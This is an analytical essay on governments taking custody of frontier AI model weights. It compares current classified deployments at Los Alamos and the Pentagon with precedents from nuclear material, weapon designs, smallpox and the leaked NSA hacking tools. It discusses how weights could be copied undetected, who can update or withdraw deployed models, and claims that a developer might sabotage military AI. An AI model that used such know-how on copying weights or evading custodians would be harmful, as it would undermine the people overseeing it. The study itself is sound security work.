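On 30 January, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install one of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models on its newest supercomputer, Venado. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two American nuclear weapons laboratories. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would work with Microsoft on the deployment, selectively review proposed uses, and have researchers with security clearances advise on safety.

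Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that, by 28 August, Venado was on the classified network and running OpenAI's o3 model. Its planned work included studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. Venado was then the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. It has 2,560 Nvidia superchips, each combining an ordinary processor with an AI chip of the same generation as the H100. A 16-chip cluster can hold the top open models, and Venado has 160 times as many AI chips, so the laboratory probably had little trouble finding room for o3.

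The best account of the delivery is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which the journalist Joshua Keating wrote after visiting Los Alamos in January 2026. He reports that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security in May 2025, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. Keating did not see the delivery, and the laboratory's two announcements do not describe it, but his account is plausible because carrying a drive is the obvious way to get a large file onto a closed system. He does not mention whether the drives were encrypted, whether anyone checked a digital fingerprint, or what happened to the drives afterwards.

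The order of events is slightly unclear because Keating dates Venado's move to the secure network to August, while the laboratory says only that it happened "earlier this year". If Keating's dates are right, the weights were on Venado for about three months before it joined that network. Los Alamos's computers have no connection to the wider internet, which would have helped protect the weights, but unclassified machines usually have looser rules about who may use them.

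About seven months passed between the announcement and Los Alamos's report that o3 was running on the classified network, even though the developer was willing and the supercomputer was already built. Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill would give the Energy Department, which oversees the laboratory, less than half that time to prepare to test every covered model. The department might be ready to test one cooperative developer's model by then, but an unwilling developer could withhold the engineers who know how to make its model run.

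### One machine for three laboratories

Los Alamos holds the model weights, while scientists at Sandia and Livermore only query the model. Keating writes that users reach it from their desktop computers, much as the public uses a chatbot. Sandia is in nearby Albuquerque, but Livermore is near San Francisco, so its questions and the model's answers presumably travel over a long-distance link. The SL5 draft still treats protecting such links as an open problem.

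Venado also runs simulations of nuclear weapons. The laboratory may have separated the model from the simulations in something like a weight enclave, but its announcements do not cover this. Its next weapons supercomputer, Mission, will bring the two kinds of work closer together. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Mission Newsletter* (2026) describes weapon simulations and frontier-scale AI models running "on a single platform". This is convenient for scientists who want a model to help with their simulations, but a custodian whose main aim was to protect the weights would keep them apart from the simulations.

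Moving Venado to the secure network cut off some unclassified research projects. Keating gives this as a major reason for building two new machines, Mission and Vision, with Vision intended for less sensitive science. He expected both to debut in the summer of 2026, but Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) later put their full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Even an organisation that has bought supercomputers for decades can't get a new one quickly, so a government that suddenly took custody of a model would probably have to displace other work to run it.

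The scientists soon came to rely on o3. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, told Keating, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." According to a later headline on the laboratory's news page, use had increased after a year of the partnership. Such reliance could complicate government custody. If officials took a dangerous model for testing and found it useful, their own staff would have reasons to oppose locking it away.

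### Claude on military networks

Anthropic's models were on classified networks before OpenAI's Pentagon agreement. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his company was the first frontier developer to deploy models on the US government's classified networks and at the National Laboratories. Anthropic had also supplied custom models to national security customers. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the resulting lawsuits included unusually specific claims about who controlled the military's copies of its models.

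Government lawyers feared that Anthropic could disrupt military operations by cutting off Claude or sending a harmful update if it disapproved of how the Pentagon was using the model. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, denied that it could. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff cannot log into the department's systems. LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026) adds that any update needs approval from both the government and the cloud provider, reportedly Amazon Web Services.

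Anthropic repeated the argument to a federal appeals court in April, saying that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them and that the Pentagon could test them beforehand, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an obvious interest in playing down its control, because the case depended on whether it was a threat. But a false statement to a court would have been a serious risk, and the Pentagon could check these claims against its own systems.

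If the claims are accurate, Anthropic cannot recall Claude from a classified network. It was able to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline within a day in June 2026 because it could switch off the service itself. On the military networks, officials or the cloud provider would have to remove the model, and Anthropic would have to take their word that no copy remained.

The lack of visibility also makes misuse harder to catch. Anthropic's contract could forbid a use, but the company might learn of a violation only if an official disclosed it. Repairs would also be slower, because a military copy with a faulty safeguard would stay vulnerable until the government and the cloud provider approved the fix.

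The Pentagon could not easily stop using Claude either. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that removing Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's systems would probably take at least three months, partly because operators would have to reconfigure the data they feed into the models. Deleting the files could be much quicker, but an order to put a model into storage would meet strong resistance if the armed forces used it every day.

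### OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon

OpenAI described a very different arrangement after reaching its own deal in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, the models will run only in the cloud. The company will operate the safeguards and update the classifiers, programs that screen for forbidden uses. Its engineers with security clearances will work alongside officials. The company will not supply versions without safety training or install models on devices in the field.

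These terms would let OpenAI check for itself whether the Pentagon was respecting the agreed limits. A company outside the government could then notice unauthorised use, which Anthropic says it could not do. But the developer's people and software would also be inside the system, where an attacker could try to exploit them. A custodian holding a seized model would have to decide whether a hostile developer's help was worth that risk.

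The two companies' accounts may differ partly because they were making different arguments. Anthropic was telling a court that it had too little control to be dangerous, while OpenAI was assuring the public that it could prevent mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI was also describing a deployment that had barely begun. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted that the company was not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses.

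OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but its account does not cover whether the company could actually switch the model off on a classified network, or who would hold the weights. An update on 2 March excluded the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless they signed a new agreement. If the Pentagon could copy the weights to another network, that exclusion would depend largely on its good faith.

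| Deployment | Where the weights are | Who can update the model | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 at Los Alamos | On a government supercomputer | Unclear, but not OpenAI over the internet | The laboratory; OpenAI's rights are unclear |
| Claude on Pentagon networks | On classified systems that reportedly involve Amazon's cloud | Anthropic, with approval from the government and the cloud provider | The government; Anthropic says it cannot do so remotely |
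| OpenAI's models under the 2026 agreement | In a cloud, with the holder of the file unclear | OpenAI updates the safeguards; control over the weights is unclear | OpenAI can end the contract; its technical control is unclear |

It is also unclear who holds the encryption keys in each case. If the cloud provider stores an encrypted file and only the Pentagon has the key, the provider's staff would find it hard to steal a usable copy. If the provider has both, the government relies on a contractor's security to protect a model it considers its own.

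### No reported theft

Nobody has publicly reported a theft of weights from Venado or the military networks. This is weak evidence that they are secure, because an agency that discovered a breach of a classified network might well keep it secret. No public audit has tested their defences.

The developers' copies were also probably easier to steal than those at a nuclear weapons laboratory, whereas a thief who wanted a model that existed only in a government vault would have to direct all their effort there. Stealing o3 has probably become less rewarding too, because open models have had since May 2025 to catch up with it.

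### What the American testing body can do

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models that developers submit voluntarily before release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and argues that this is too little to assess models systematically. He wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year, a figure that the America First Policy Institute and an early draft of a House bill also proposed.

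CAISI's budget would be very small for a custodian. A single class 4 operation on RAND's scale may cost up to $10 million, two-thirds of CAISI's entire budget. Even a $100 million budget would have to cover evaluators, computing and security. By comparison, the Energy Department announced a $320 million initiative in 2025 to use AI in science.

CAISI can test a model without holding its weights, by giving it questions and tasks while it runs on the developer's servers. Sexton does not describe any transfer of the weights. CAISI can download open models, but there is no public sign that it stores closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute has also tested unreleased models, including OpenAI's o1, which it tested jointly with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Public accounts of that work do not mention the institutes taking custody of the weights.

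This kind of access spares a small agency from guarding the file, but it leaves the agency dependent on the developer. The developer can see what the testers ask and may be able to change the model between tests. Under a voluntary scheme, it can also withdraw. Officials would have a much stronger case for holding their own copy if they wanted to study a model after an accident, when the developer would have the most to hide.

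Better testing would also help officials decide which models to take. Sexton writes that the June 2026 order against Fable 5 was not based on a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. A government that seized weights because of such a report could be guarding a model no more dangerous than competing models.

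Sexton considers licensing private auditors as an alternative to expanding CAISI. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would require such an auditor to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. Private auditors would find it harder to obtain classified information, and because AI companies would pay them, they might be reluctant to report bad news.

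Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would send weights to the Energy Department instead, which makes sense because the department has classified supercomputers. But CAISI already tests models before release, and the bill gives it no role. The department would have to borrow CAISI's evaluators or hire its own, and every evaluator who worked directly with the weights would need vetting.

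## Precedents from nuclear material, weapon designs and smallpox

American agencies have run frontier models on classified networks for only about two years. States have held nuclear material and weapon designs since the 1940s, and two laboratories have been the only authorised stores of smallpox virus since the 1980s. Nuclear material has the best-documented record, but unlike weights, it cannot be copied. Weapon designs are a closer match to weights because they are information.

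### Guards, inspectors and accounts

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. States protect these materials with several layers of security. Y-12, a plant in Tennessee that processes and stores uranium for American weapons, has armed guards, cameras, fences with sensors and a fortified storage building.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly building them, so the possible violator is the government that employs the guards. They seal containers, install cameras, and compare the operator's records with their own measurements. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, points out that the agency has no formal authority over theft by terrorists or criminals, which each state must prevent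 for itself.

Material accounting helps with both jobs. Staff measure the stocks and flows of nuclear material over a period, usually a year, and calculate how much is missing:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg and ships 870 kg. It should have 150 kg left, but staff measure only 142 kg, so 8 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly the amount of plutonium someone might be able to make a bomb from. Either someone has stolen the 8 kg, or the measurements are slightly wrong.

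To tell a real loss from error, the plant has to know how much its balance varies by chance. If nothing is missing, errors will push the balance more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero only 5 per cent of the time, so an alarm set at that point will have a 5 per cent false alarm rate. A real loss must be twice as large, or 3.29 standard deviations, to set off the alarm 95 per cent of the time. Lyman gives the same factor. Dividing 8 kg, a bomb's worth, by 3.29 gives about 2.4 kg, the largest standard deviation at which the plant can reliably detect a loss of that size.

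Large plants account for their material much less accurately. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 per cent at plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, which is 9 kg of the year's receipts for the plant in the example. Japan built its Rokkasho plant to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, and Lyman cites an estimate that 246 kg of plutonium would have to go missing there before inspectors could be 95 per cent sure of a diversion. The table applies the same formula to all three cases.

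| Case | Measurement error | Alarm goes off above | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error needed to meet the goal | 2.4 kg | 4 kg | 95% | 8 kg |
| Example plant | 9 kg | 15 kg | 22% | 30 kg |
| Rokkasho at full capacity | 75 kg | 123 kg | 6% | 246 kg |

At Rokkasho, an alarm would be hardly more likely after the theft of a bomb's worth of plutonium than in a year with no theft. Taking stock more often does not necessarily help. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to the statistics, explains that one balance over the whole time is the most sensitive test for a slow theft spread over several periods. More frequent balances can catch a sudden theft earlier or show where it happened.

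The target may be too generous. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) cites an earlier argument by Cochran's organisation that the official estimates of how much material a bomb needs are about eight times too high. If so, the measurement error would have to be about 0.3 kg.

Accounting has nonetheless exposed real problems, though slowly. By 1994 the operator of a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. Lyman reports that much of it was powder stuck inside the equipment, and that the operator spent $100 million cleaning and replacing equipment to reduce the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg. At Thorp, a British plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Nobody noticed for about eight months, and accounting staff then found the problem before the safety systems detected it.

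Inspectors also need regular access. PBS News' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported that the IAEA had gone five months without access to Iran's nuclear material at sites affected by the war of June 2025. Iran's last known stock included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. The agency warned that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", so if inspectors returned, they would have to reconstruct what had happened in their absence.

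### A copied file leaves the balance at zero

The IAEA expects a small discrepancy for powders and liquids. Inspectors can count sealed items such as fuel rods, so the balance for those should be exactly zero. A government could count its drives of model weights in the same way. If it starts the year with two drives, receives none, ships none and ends with two, the balance is 2 + 0 − 0 − 2 = 0.

If an insider takes one drive out of the safe, copies the file and puts the drive back, the balance is still zero and the digital fingerprint still matches, so better measurement cannot reveal the copying. Someone who copies weights has no loss to hide, unlike a government that diverts some of its own declared uranium. The IAEA lists ways a government could hide such a loss, such as substituting dummy fuel, borrowing material from another site for the length of an inspection, or falsifying the records.

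A periodic check would also come too late. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, and one to three weeks if it started from a pure compound. The agency usually aims to detect the loss of such material within a month, which Cochran finds puzzling because the thief could have finished by then. Someone who stole readable weights and had suitable chips ready could use the model the same day.

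A custodian of weights therefore has to monitor opportunities to copy them. It can record every time staff open the safe or combine the parts of a split key, and measure all the data leaving an enclave. Counting remains useful for drives and AI chips, because a stolen one would be missing. Counting does not work for the key parts because, like the weights, they are numbers that somebody could write down.

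### Uranium from Kazakhstan

One of the closest precedents for surrender is Project Sapphire, in which Kazakhstan gave the United States about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium in 1994. The uranium was left over from a Soviet submarine programme and was stored with little protection at the nearly bankrupt Ulba Metallurgical Plant. Kassenova (2022) estimates in *Project Sapphire* that it was enough for 20 bombs.

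Kazakhstan made the first approach in September 1993, when the plant's director discreetly contacted Andy Weber, an American diplomat. In December a messenger gave Weber a note stating the uranium's quantity and enrichment. The US government asked for more information, then did nothing for a month. Some officials wanted Russia to take the uranium back, but the Russian government showed no interest. An American expert sampled the uranium in March 1994, and a team of 31 arrived in October.

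According to the National Security Archive (2014), which published declassified records of the operation, the team worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, for four weeks. They packed the uranium into 448 shipping containers. Military aircraft flew it to Delaware on 20 and 21 November, about 14 months after the first approach, and trucks took it to Y-12, where the government planned to dilute it.

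Even this friendly operation had security lapses. Kassenova writes that civilian members of the team disclosed sensitive information on unsecured calls home and discussed classified details in the hotel lobby. On the night of the move, the trucks carrying the uranium slid on black ice. The team had also not measured the uranium well enough to show that it met Y-12's storage standards, and the Energy Department never carried out its plan to sample the material there.

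Accounts differ slightly on how much highly enriched uranium the team removed from Ulba. The official *Project Sapphire After Action Report* gives 600 kg and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* gives 581 kg, a difference that may be due to rounding. Transitions Online's *The Changing Nuclear Threat* adds that the team removed more than the declared inventory, so Ulba's records were apparently wrong. A developer's list of copies of its model weights could also be wrong, and the unlisted copies would not be in stray containers that officials could find.

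The price is less certain. Time's *Arms Control* cited a Pentagon source who put it at about $100 million in cash and other assistance. Kassenova describes payment for the uranium and aid in kind, including medical supplies, computers and patrol vehicles. She attributes the operation's success above all to trust between the two governments. She reports that Kazakhstan later told American officials about other dangers, including tons of plutonium in spent fuel and poorly protected collections of rare diseases. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that Kazakhstan has since offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at the same plant.

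Sapphire was a small part of a larger effort. Through the Nunn-Lugar programme, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons across the former Soviet Union. Russia had up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and in July 1994 the American embassy in Moscow reported that workers at two weapons laboratories had gone three months without pay. That year the United States and Russia concluded a deal to dilute uranium from Russian warheads and sell it to American power plants as fuel. By the end of 2013 the deal had eliminated 500 tonnes, more than 800 times as much as Sapphire removed. According to the National Security Archive, the power companies bought the fuel at no net cost to American taxpayers.

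Nobody can show how many thefts these programmes prevented, but they reduced what there was to steal. Ulba no longer had the uranium once the aircraft left. Buying a copy of a developer's weights would not have this effect unless the developer also deleted its own copies. Sapphire also depended on an owner that wanted to get rid of the material, whereas a company that expects to earn billions from its model has a strong reason to keep it.

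### The break-in at Y-12

Y-12, where Kazakhstan's uranium went, had a reputation as one of the most secure facilities in the United States and planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that stores the plant's highly enriched uranium. They defaced the outside of the building and beat on the wall with a hammer.

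The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found "multiple system failures on several levels". A fixed camera covering the area where the activists got in had been out of service for about six months. Another camera picked them up, but the officer operating it didn't notice. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside, and guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to reach the activists stayed in his vehicle to answer a phone call and noticed them only when they walked up to surrender.

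The alarms detected the intruders, and an assessment that May had found that the system was highly likely to do so. But a senior official thought that frequent false alarms, and relying on guards to make up for broken equipment, may have made the guards complacent. OpenAI's staff reacted similarly in June 2026, when they saw a warning about their agents and let the test continue. A government that watches a weight store closely will get false alarms too, and its staff will have to treat every alarm as a possible theft.

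Management had made the site's security problems worse. One contractor ran the cameras and sensors while another employed the guards. Both the contractors and the government received daily lists of broken equipment, but nobody assessed the combined effect of the faults. Federal officials told the inspectors that under a new oversight system they could not intervene as long as the contractor had some substitute measure in place. The officials' quarterly reports on the site were positive, partly because they relied on the contractors' self-assessments.

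Repairs after the break-in at Y-12 took longer than might have been expected, and one camera broke again within days of being fixed. In October 2012, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* confirmed that a test of the guards' knowledge had been compromised, including the answers. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* quotes a 2015 audit that found the site had spent more than $50 million on improvements and still had no comprehensive way to manage and integrate its security systems.

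The activists never got inside the building, and no uranium was missing. Y-12 is only one site, and its guards might have responded better to an armed attack. But the Energy Department, which is responsible for Y-12, would receive weights under Hawley and Blumenthal's Senate bill. The failures at Y-12 are a reason for the bill to require regular security tests by people who can order repairs and do not answer to the department or its contractors.

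### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed placing the whole nuclear field under international control. Under the plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

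The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishing countries that broke the rules. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never put it into effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The dispute was mostly about which side would have to trust the other first. A country with the leading AI model would face the same problem if it had to surrender the model before it could check what its rivals were hiding.

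### Libya's weapon designs

Governments have tried to take custody of nuclear weapon designs as well as material. In December 2003, Libya announced that it would end its secret weapons programme. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold it equipment and supplied documents on how to design and build a bomb. The design appeared to be a Chinese one from the 1960s. Libya told the IAEA that it had received the documents around the end of 2001 and had done nothing to assess or use them.

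In January 2004 the agency's inspectors sealed the documents, and an aircraft took them to the United States, where they stayed under the agency's seal. Only inspectors from countries that already had nuclear weapons examined the designs, so no one else learned how to make a bomb from the inspection. A few days later another aircraft carried about 25 tonnes of equipment and other documents to Oak Ridge.

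This was an unusually good handover of dangerous information. The owner cooperated, the custodian already had better designs and little use for these, and the seal let an outside body tell whether the custodian had opened them. A seal could do the same for an encrypted drive of model weights. It would not help once officials wanted to run the model, because they would have to break the seal to load the file.

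The seal covered only Libya's set of the documents. Khan's network had been selling designs for profit, so it had good reason to keep other copies. The IAEA wrote in a September 2008 report on Libya that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. Some of those files had turned up in Switzerland.

### The Tinner files

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, and his sons Urs and Marco worked for Khan's network. Swiss prosecutors opened an investigation in 2004 and seized the family's papers and computers. The digital files included designs for a nuclear weapon. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, reported in 2008 that some of the designs were for a smaller, more advanced warhead than the one in Libya's documents, and that nobody could be sure who else had received them.

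The Swiss government now had bomb designs that it did not think it should keep. In November 2007 the cabinet ordered them destroyed, along with plans for centrifuges (machines that enrich uranium) and much of the other evidence. IAEA staff supervised the work, which was finished by early 2008. The public learned of it that May, when President Pascal Couchepin said the government had destroyed the plans to keep them from terrorists and other states.

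In December 2008, officials found more copies in the archive of the federal prosecutor's office. Investigators had evidently copied material for their case, and the people who organised the destruction had missed these copies. Switzerland had failed to list everything it held, even though it had full legal power to search its own offices, foreign experts were watching, and there was no sign that anyone had hidden the files on purpose.

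The Swiss case is probably the best evidence of what would happen if a government tried to destroy a surrendered model. An agency that tested the weights would make copies, and a later search could miss some, as the Swiss search did. The Swiss could also do little about any copies that Khan's other customers or partners had kept.

Destruction also damaged the criminal case. A Swiss parliamentary intelligence oversight committee reported in January 2009 that the cabinet had gone too far, because it could have dealt with the weapon designs without losing so much other evidence. In June 2009 the cabinet decided to destroy about 100 newly found pages on weapon design and keep the rest for the prosecution. The investigating magistrate wanted all the material, and in July police acting for him searched federal police premises for the keys to the safe. The Tinners admitted breaking export laws,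 and a court convicted them in 2012 after a shortened procedure.

Switzerland may also have destroyed the files to hide the Tinners' work for the CIA. The New York Times reported in August 2008 that American officials had urged the destruction partly for that reason. The Swiss government maintained that it had acted for security reasons, and both motives may have played a part. A government that destroys a dangerous model could likewise destroy evidence of how its own agencies had used it, which is a good reason to give a court some say over the decision.

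Countries with nuclear weapons have also struggled to keep track of their own design information. In May 2000, staff at Los Alamos discovered that two hard drives were missing from a vault. The drives held classified weapons data for a nuclear emergency response team. They turned up the following month behind a photocopier, in an area that investigators had already searched. Recovering the drives could not rule out that someone had copied them.

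Leaked weapon designs have so far done less harm than these failures might suggest. Libya had a design for about two years but built no bomb because it lacked the uranium. A stolen design is little use without tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment and material that governments watch closely. Using stolen weights requires nothing nearly as hard to get.

### Two stores of smallpox

Smallpox has been the subject of the longest dispute over whether to keep or destroy a dangerous material. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Dozens of laboratories had held the virus in the 1970s, and the danger of keeping it became obvious in 1978, when a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox in an outbreak linked to a university laboratory. Over the next few years, countries destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two authorised stores.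 One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other, in Russia, moved from Moscow to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, in 1994. International inspectors visit both every two years.

The smallpox virus, like model weights, can be copied. Someone can grow more of it from a tiny sample, so counting vials would not reveal a careful theft. Consolidating the stocks in two authorised stores also depended on countries telling the truth about what they had. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said that the Soviet Union, which ran one of the two stores, had made smallpox by the ton as a weapon while publicly supporting eradication.

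Even honest laboratories overlooked samples. On 1 July 2014, Food and Drug Administration staff were clearing a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, when they found old vials labelled as smallpox. They were among 327 vials in the room, which included samples of other diseases. The smallpox vials apparently dated from the 1950s, and the laboratory had been transferred between the two agencies in 1972. CDC scientists found smallpox DNA in six of the vials and grew live virus from two. The CDC destroyed the smallpox vials in February 2015 with international observers present.

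For decades, the United States told the world that its only smallpox virus was in Atlanta, but six forgotten vials were in a cold room elsewhere. Officials had no reason to lie about the vials and believed what they said, though a treaty partner could not easily have distinguished their mistake from a cover-up. Freeze-dried virus in a sealed tube can survive for decades. A terabyte of model weights on an unlabelled backup drive could be just as easy to forget, although drives usually fail sooner.

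In 1996 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, recommended destroying the last official stocks of smallpox virus by June 1999. It postponed the deadline and has put off a decision ever since. Those who want destruction argue that an accident or theft at either store could restart a disease that killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. They also point out that scientists already know the virus's genetic sequence and have effective vaccines. Opponents reply that other samples may exist, and that researchers need live virus to test new treatments in case somebody uses one in an attack.

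Research has narrowed the disagreement over keeping the virus. By 2013, most members of the organisation's advisory committee thought that only work on antiviral drugs still required live virus. American regulators later approved two smallpox drugs that work in different ways, tecovirimat in 2018 and brincidofovir in 2021. Those approvals weakened the case for keeping the virus, although some scientists still want it for work on further treatments.

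In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had built horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA fragments for about $100,000. The result can be used to argue both for and against destroying the remaining smallpox stocks. If a skilled laboratory could remake the virus, destroying the stocks would be less final, but scientists would also lose less because they could recreate the virus in an emergency. Similarly, a developer that deletes its model weights but keeps the code, data and training method could train much the same model again, at a lower cost each year.

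The argument for keeping smallpox is strongest if the virus exists elsewhere and researchers can use the official stock to prepare for an outbreak. A government could make the same argument for keeping a dangerous model, for example to find software flaws before a thief uses a stolen copy to find them. That would justify keeping the model only while the work continued. Someone other than the custodian would have to decide when the work was over, since the smallpox stocks were due to be destroyed by 1999 and still exist.

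### What carries over to model weights

The four things differ in how a custodian could notice a theft and in what the thief could do next.

| | Highly enriched uranium | Weapon design | Smallpox virus | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would a stocktake reveal a theft? | Yes, if the loss is larger than the measurement error | Only if the original is gone | Only if a vial is gone | Only if a drive is gone |
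| What else does the thief need? | A design and a skilled workshop | Uranium or plutonium, and a skilled workshop | A laboratory and skilled staff | A few chips, and the key if the file is encrypted |
| Can somebody remake it after destruction? | Yes, with an enrichment plant | Yes, with skilled designers | Probably, from its sequence | Yes, with the training method, data and many chips |
| How long does it stay dangerous? | Indefinitely | Decades | Indefinitely | Perhaps a year or two, unless it is used for something irreversible |

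Physical protection is the practice that applies best to model weights. A government could guard encrypted drives much as it guards uranium, but more cheaply, because drives are small, give off no radiation and never need processing. It could also copy the arrangement for Libya's documents by having a court or foreign inspectors seal the container.

When a bomb design leaks, governments can still stop most people from getting the material to build it. Controls on chips would do much less to stop somebody from running a stolen model, because running one takes so few chips. A custodian of weights has to prevent the first copy from getting out, whereas nuclear guards can sometimes recover stolen material.

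A model's short useful life is the only difference from these precedents that makes the custodian's job easier. Switzerland had to worry about designs that would still be dangerous decades later, and the smallpox stores have no natural end date. If a model loses most of its value to thieves within a year or two, its custodian needs to keep guards alert and equipment working only for that long. Even that would take more discipline than was shown at Y-12, a leading nuclear site where a camera was out of service for half a year.

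## Precedents from government hacking tools and seized digital assets

Hacking tools are a closer match to model weights than uranium or smallpox virus, because they are files that a thief can copy in minutes and run on ordinary computers. The most valuable are exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to break into the machines running it. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix. Intelligence agencies build or buy large collections of exploits and try hard to keep them secret. Within seven months in 2016 and 2017, the public learned that both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA had lost part of theirs.

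### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted a set of hacking tools online and offered to auction more. It claimed to have taken them from the Equation Group, the Russian security firm Kaspersky's name for a very capable hacking team that most specialists believed was part of the NSA. The files included working exploits for Cisco firewalls, and Cisco confirmed that one of them used a flaw it had not known about. The auction raised almost nothing. The group released more batches over the following months. The most damaging, published on 14 April 2017, included several exploits for Microsoft Windows.

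The NSA has never publicly explained how the Shadow Brokers obtained its hacking tools. Most of the first files the group released dated from 2013 or earlier, so they may have been copied about three years before the release. Reuters reported in September 2016 that investigators were considering whether an NSA operator had left the tools on an outside computer during an operation, where Russian hackers found them. The operator had reportedly admitted the mistake soon afterwards, but the agency did not warn the companies whose products were at risk. The other main possibility is that an insider took the tools. A contractor and an employee both went to prison for taking large amounts of classified material home, but prosecutors never accused either of supplying the group.

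An agency can also lose a tool by using it. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had started using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, five months before the first Shadow Brokers release. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them from the traffic of an NSA attack. Hacking tools have to be deployed against outside systems, whereas a government can test a model without the weights leaving the enclave. A custodian of weights could therefore avoid both this route and the one Reuters described, but a disloyal employee could still leak the weights.

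### WannaCry and NotPetya

One of the Windows exploits, EternalBlue, used a flaw in Windows network file sharing that let an attacker take over a machine without its owner clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit.

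On 12 May a program called WannaCry began encrypting people's files and demanding a ransom. It used EternalBlue to copy itself between computers, and within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, halted most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

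NotPetya followed on 27 June. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence, which had hijacked the updates of a Ukrainian accounting program to distribute it. It then spread through company networks using two leaked NSA exploits, one of them EternalBlue, and passwords it collected on the way. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back.

Estimates of the damage from WannaCry range from several hundred million dollars to about $4 billion, the latter from the risk-modelling firm Cyence. The British health department put the cost to the National Health Service alone at £92 million, most of it for computer repairs and upgrades after the attack. But researchers at Imperial College London estimated £5.9 million, counting only the hospital care that the infected trusts could not provide.

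A former White House official confirmed to Wired an American government estimate that NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage. The six largest company losses that Wired listed, including $870 million at the drug maker Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk, add up to about $2.3 billion, so more than three-quarters of the estimate comes from smaller or unpublished losses. It is also unclear how much of the damage the NSA's exploits caused, since NotPetya could spread with stolen passwords alone. WannaCry relied on EternalBlue to spread, so its link to the leak is much stronger.

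### What the CIA found out about its own loss

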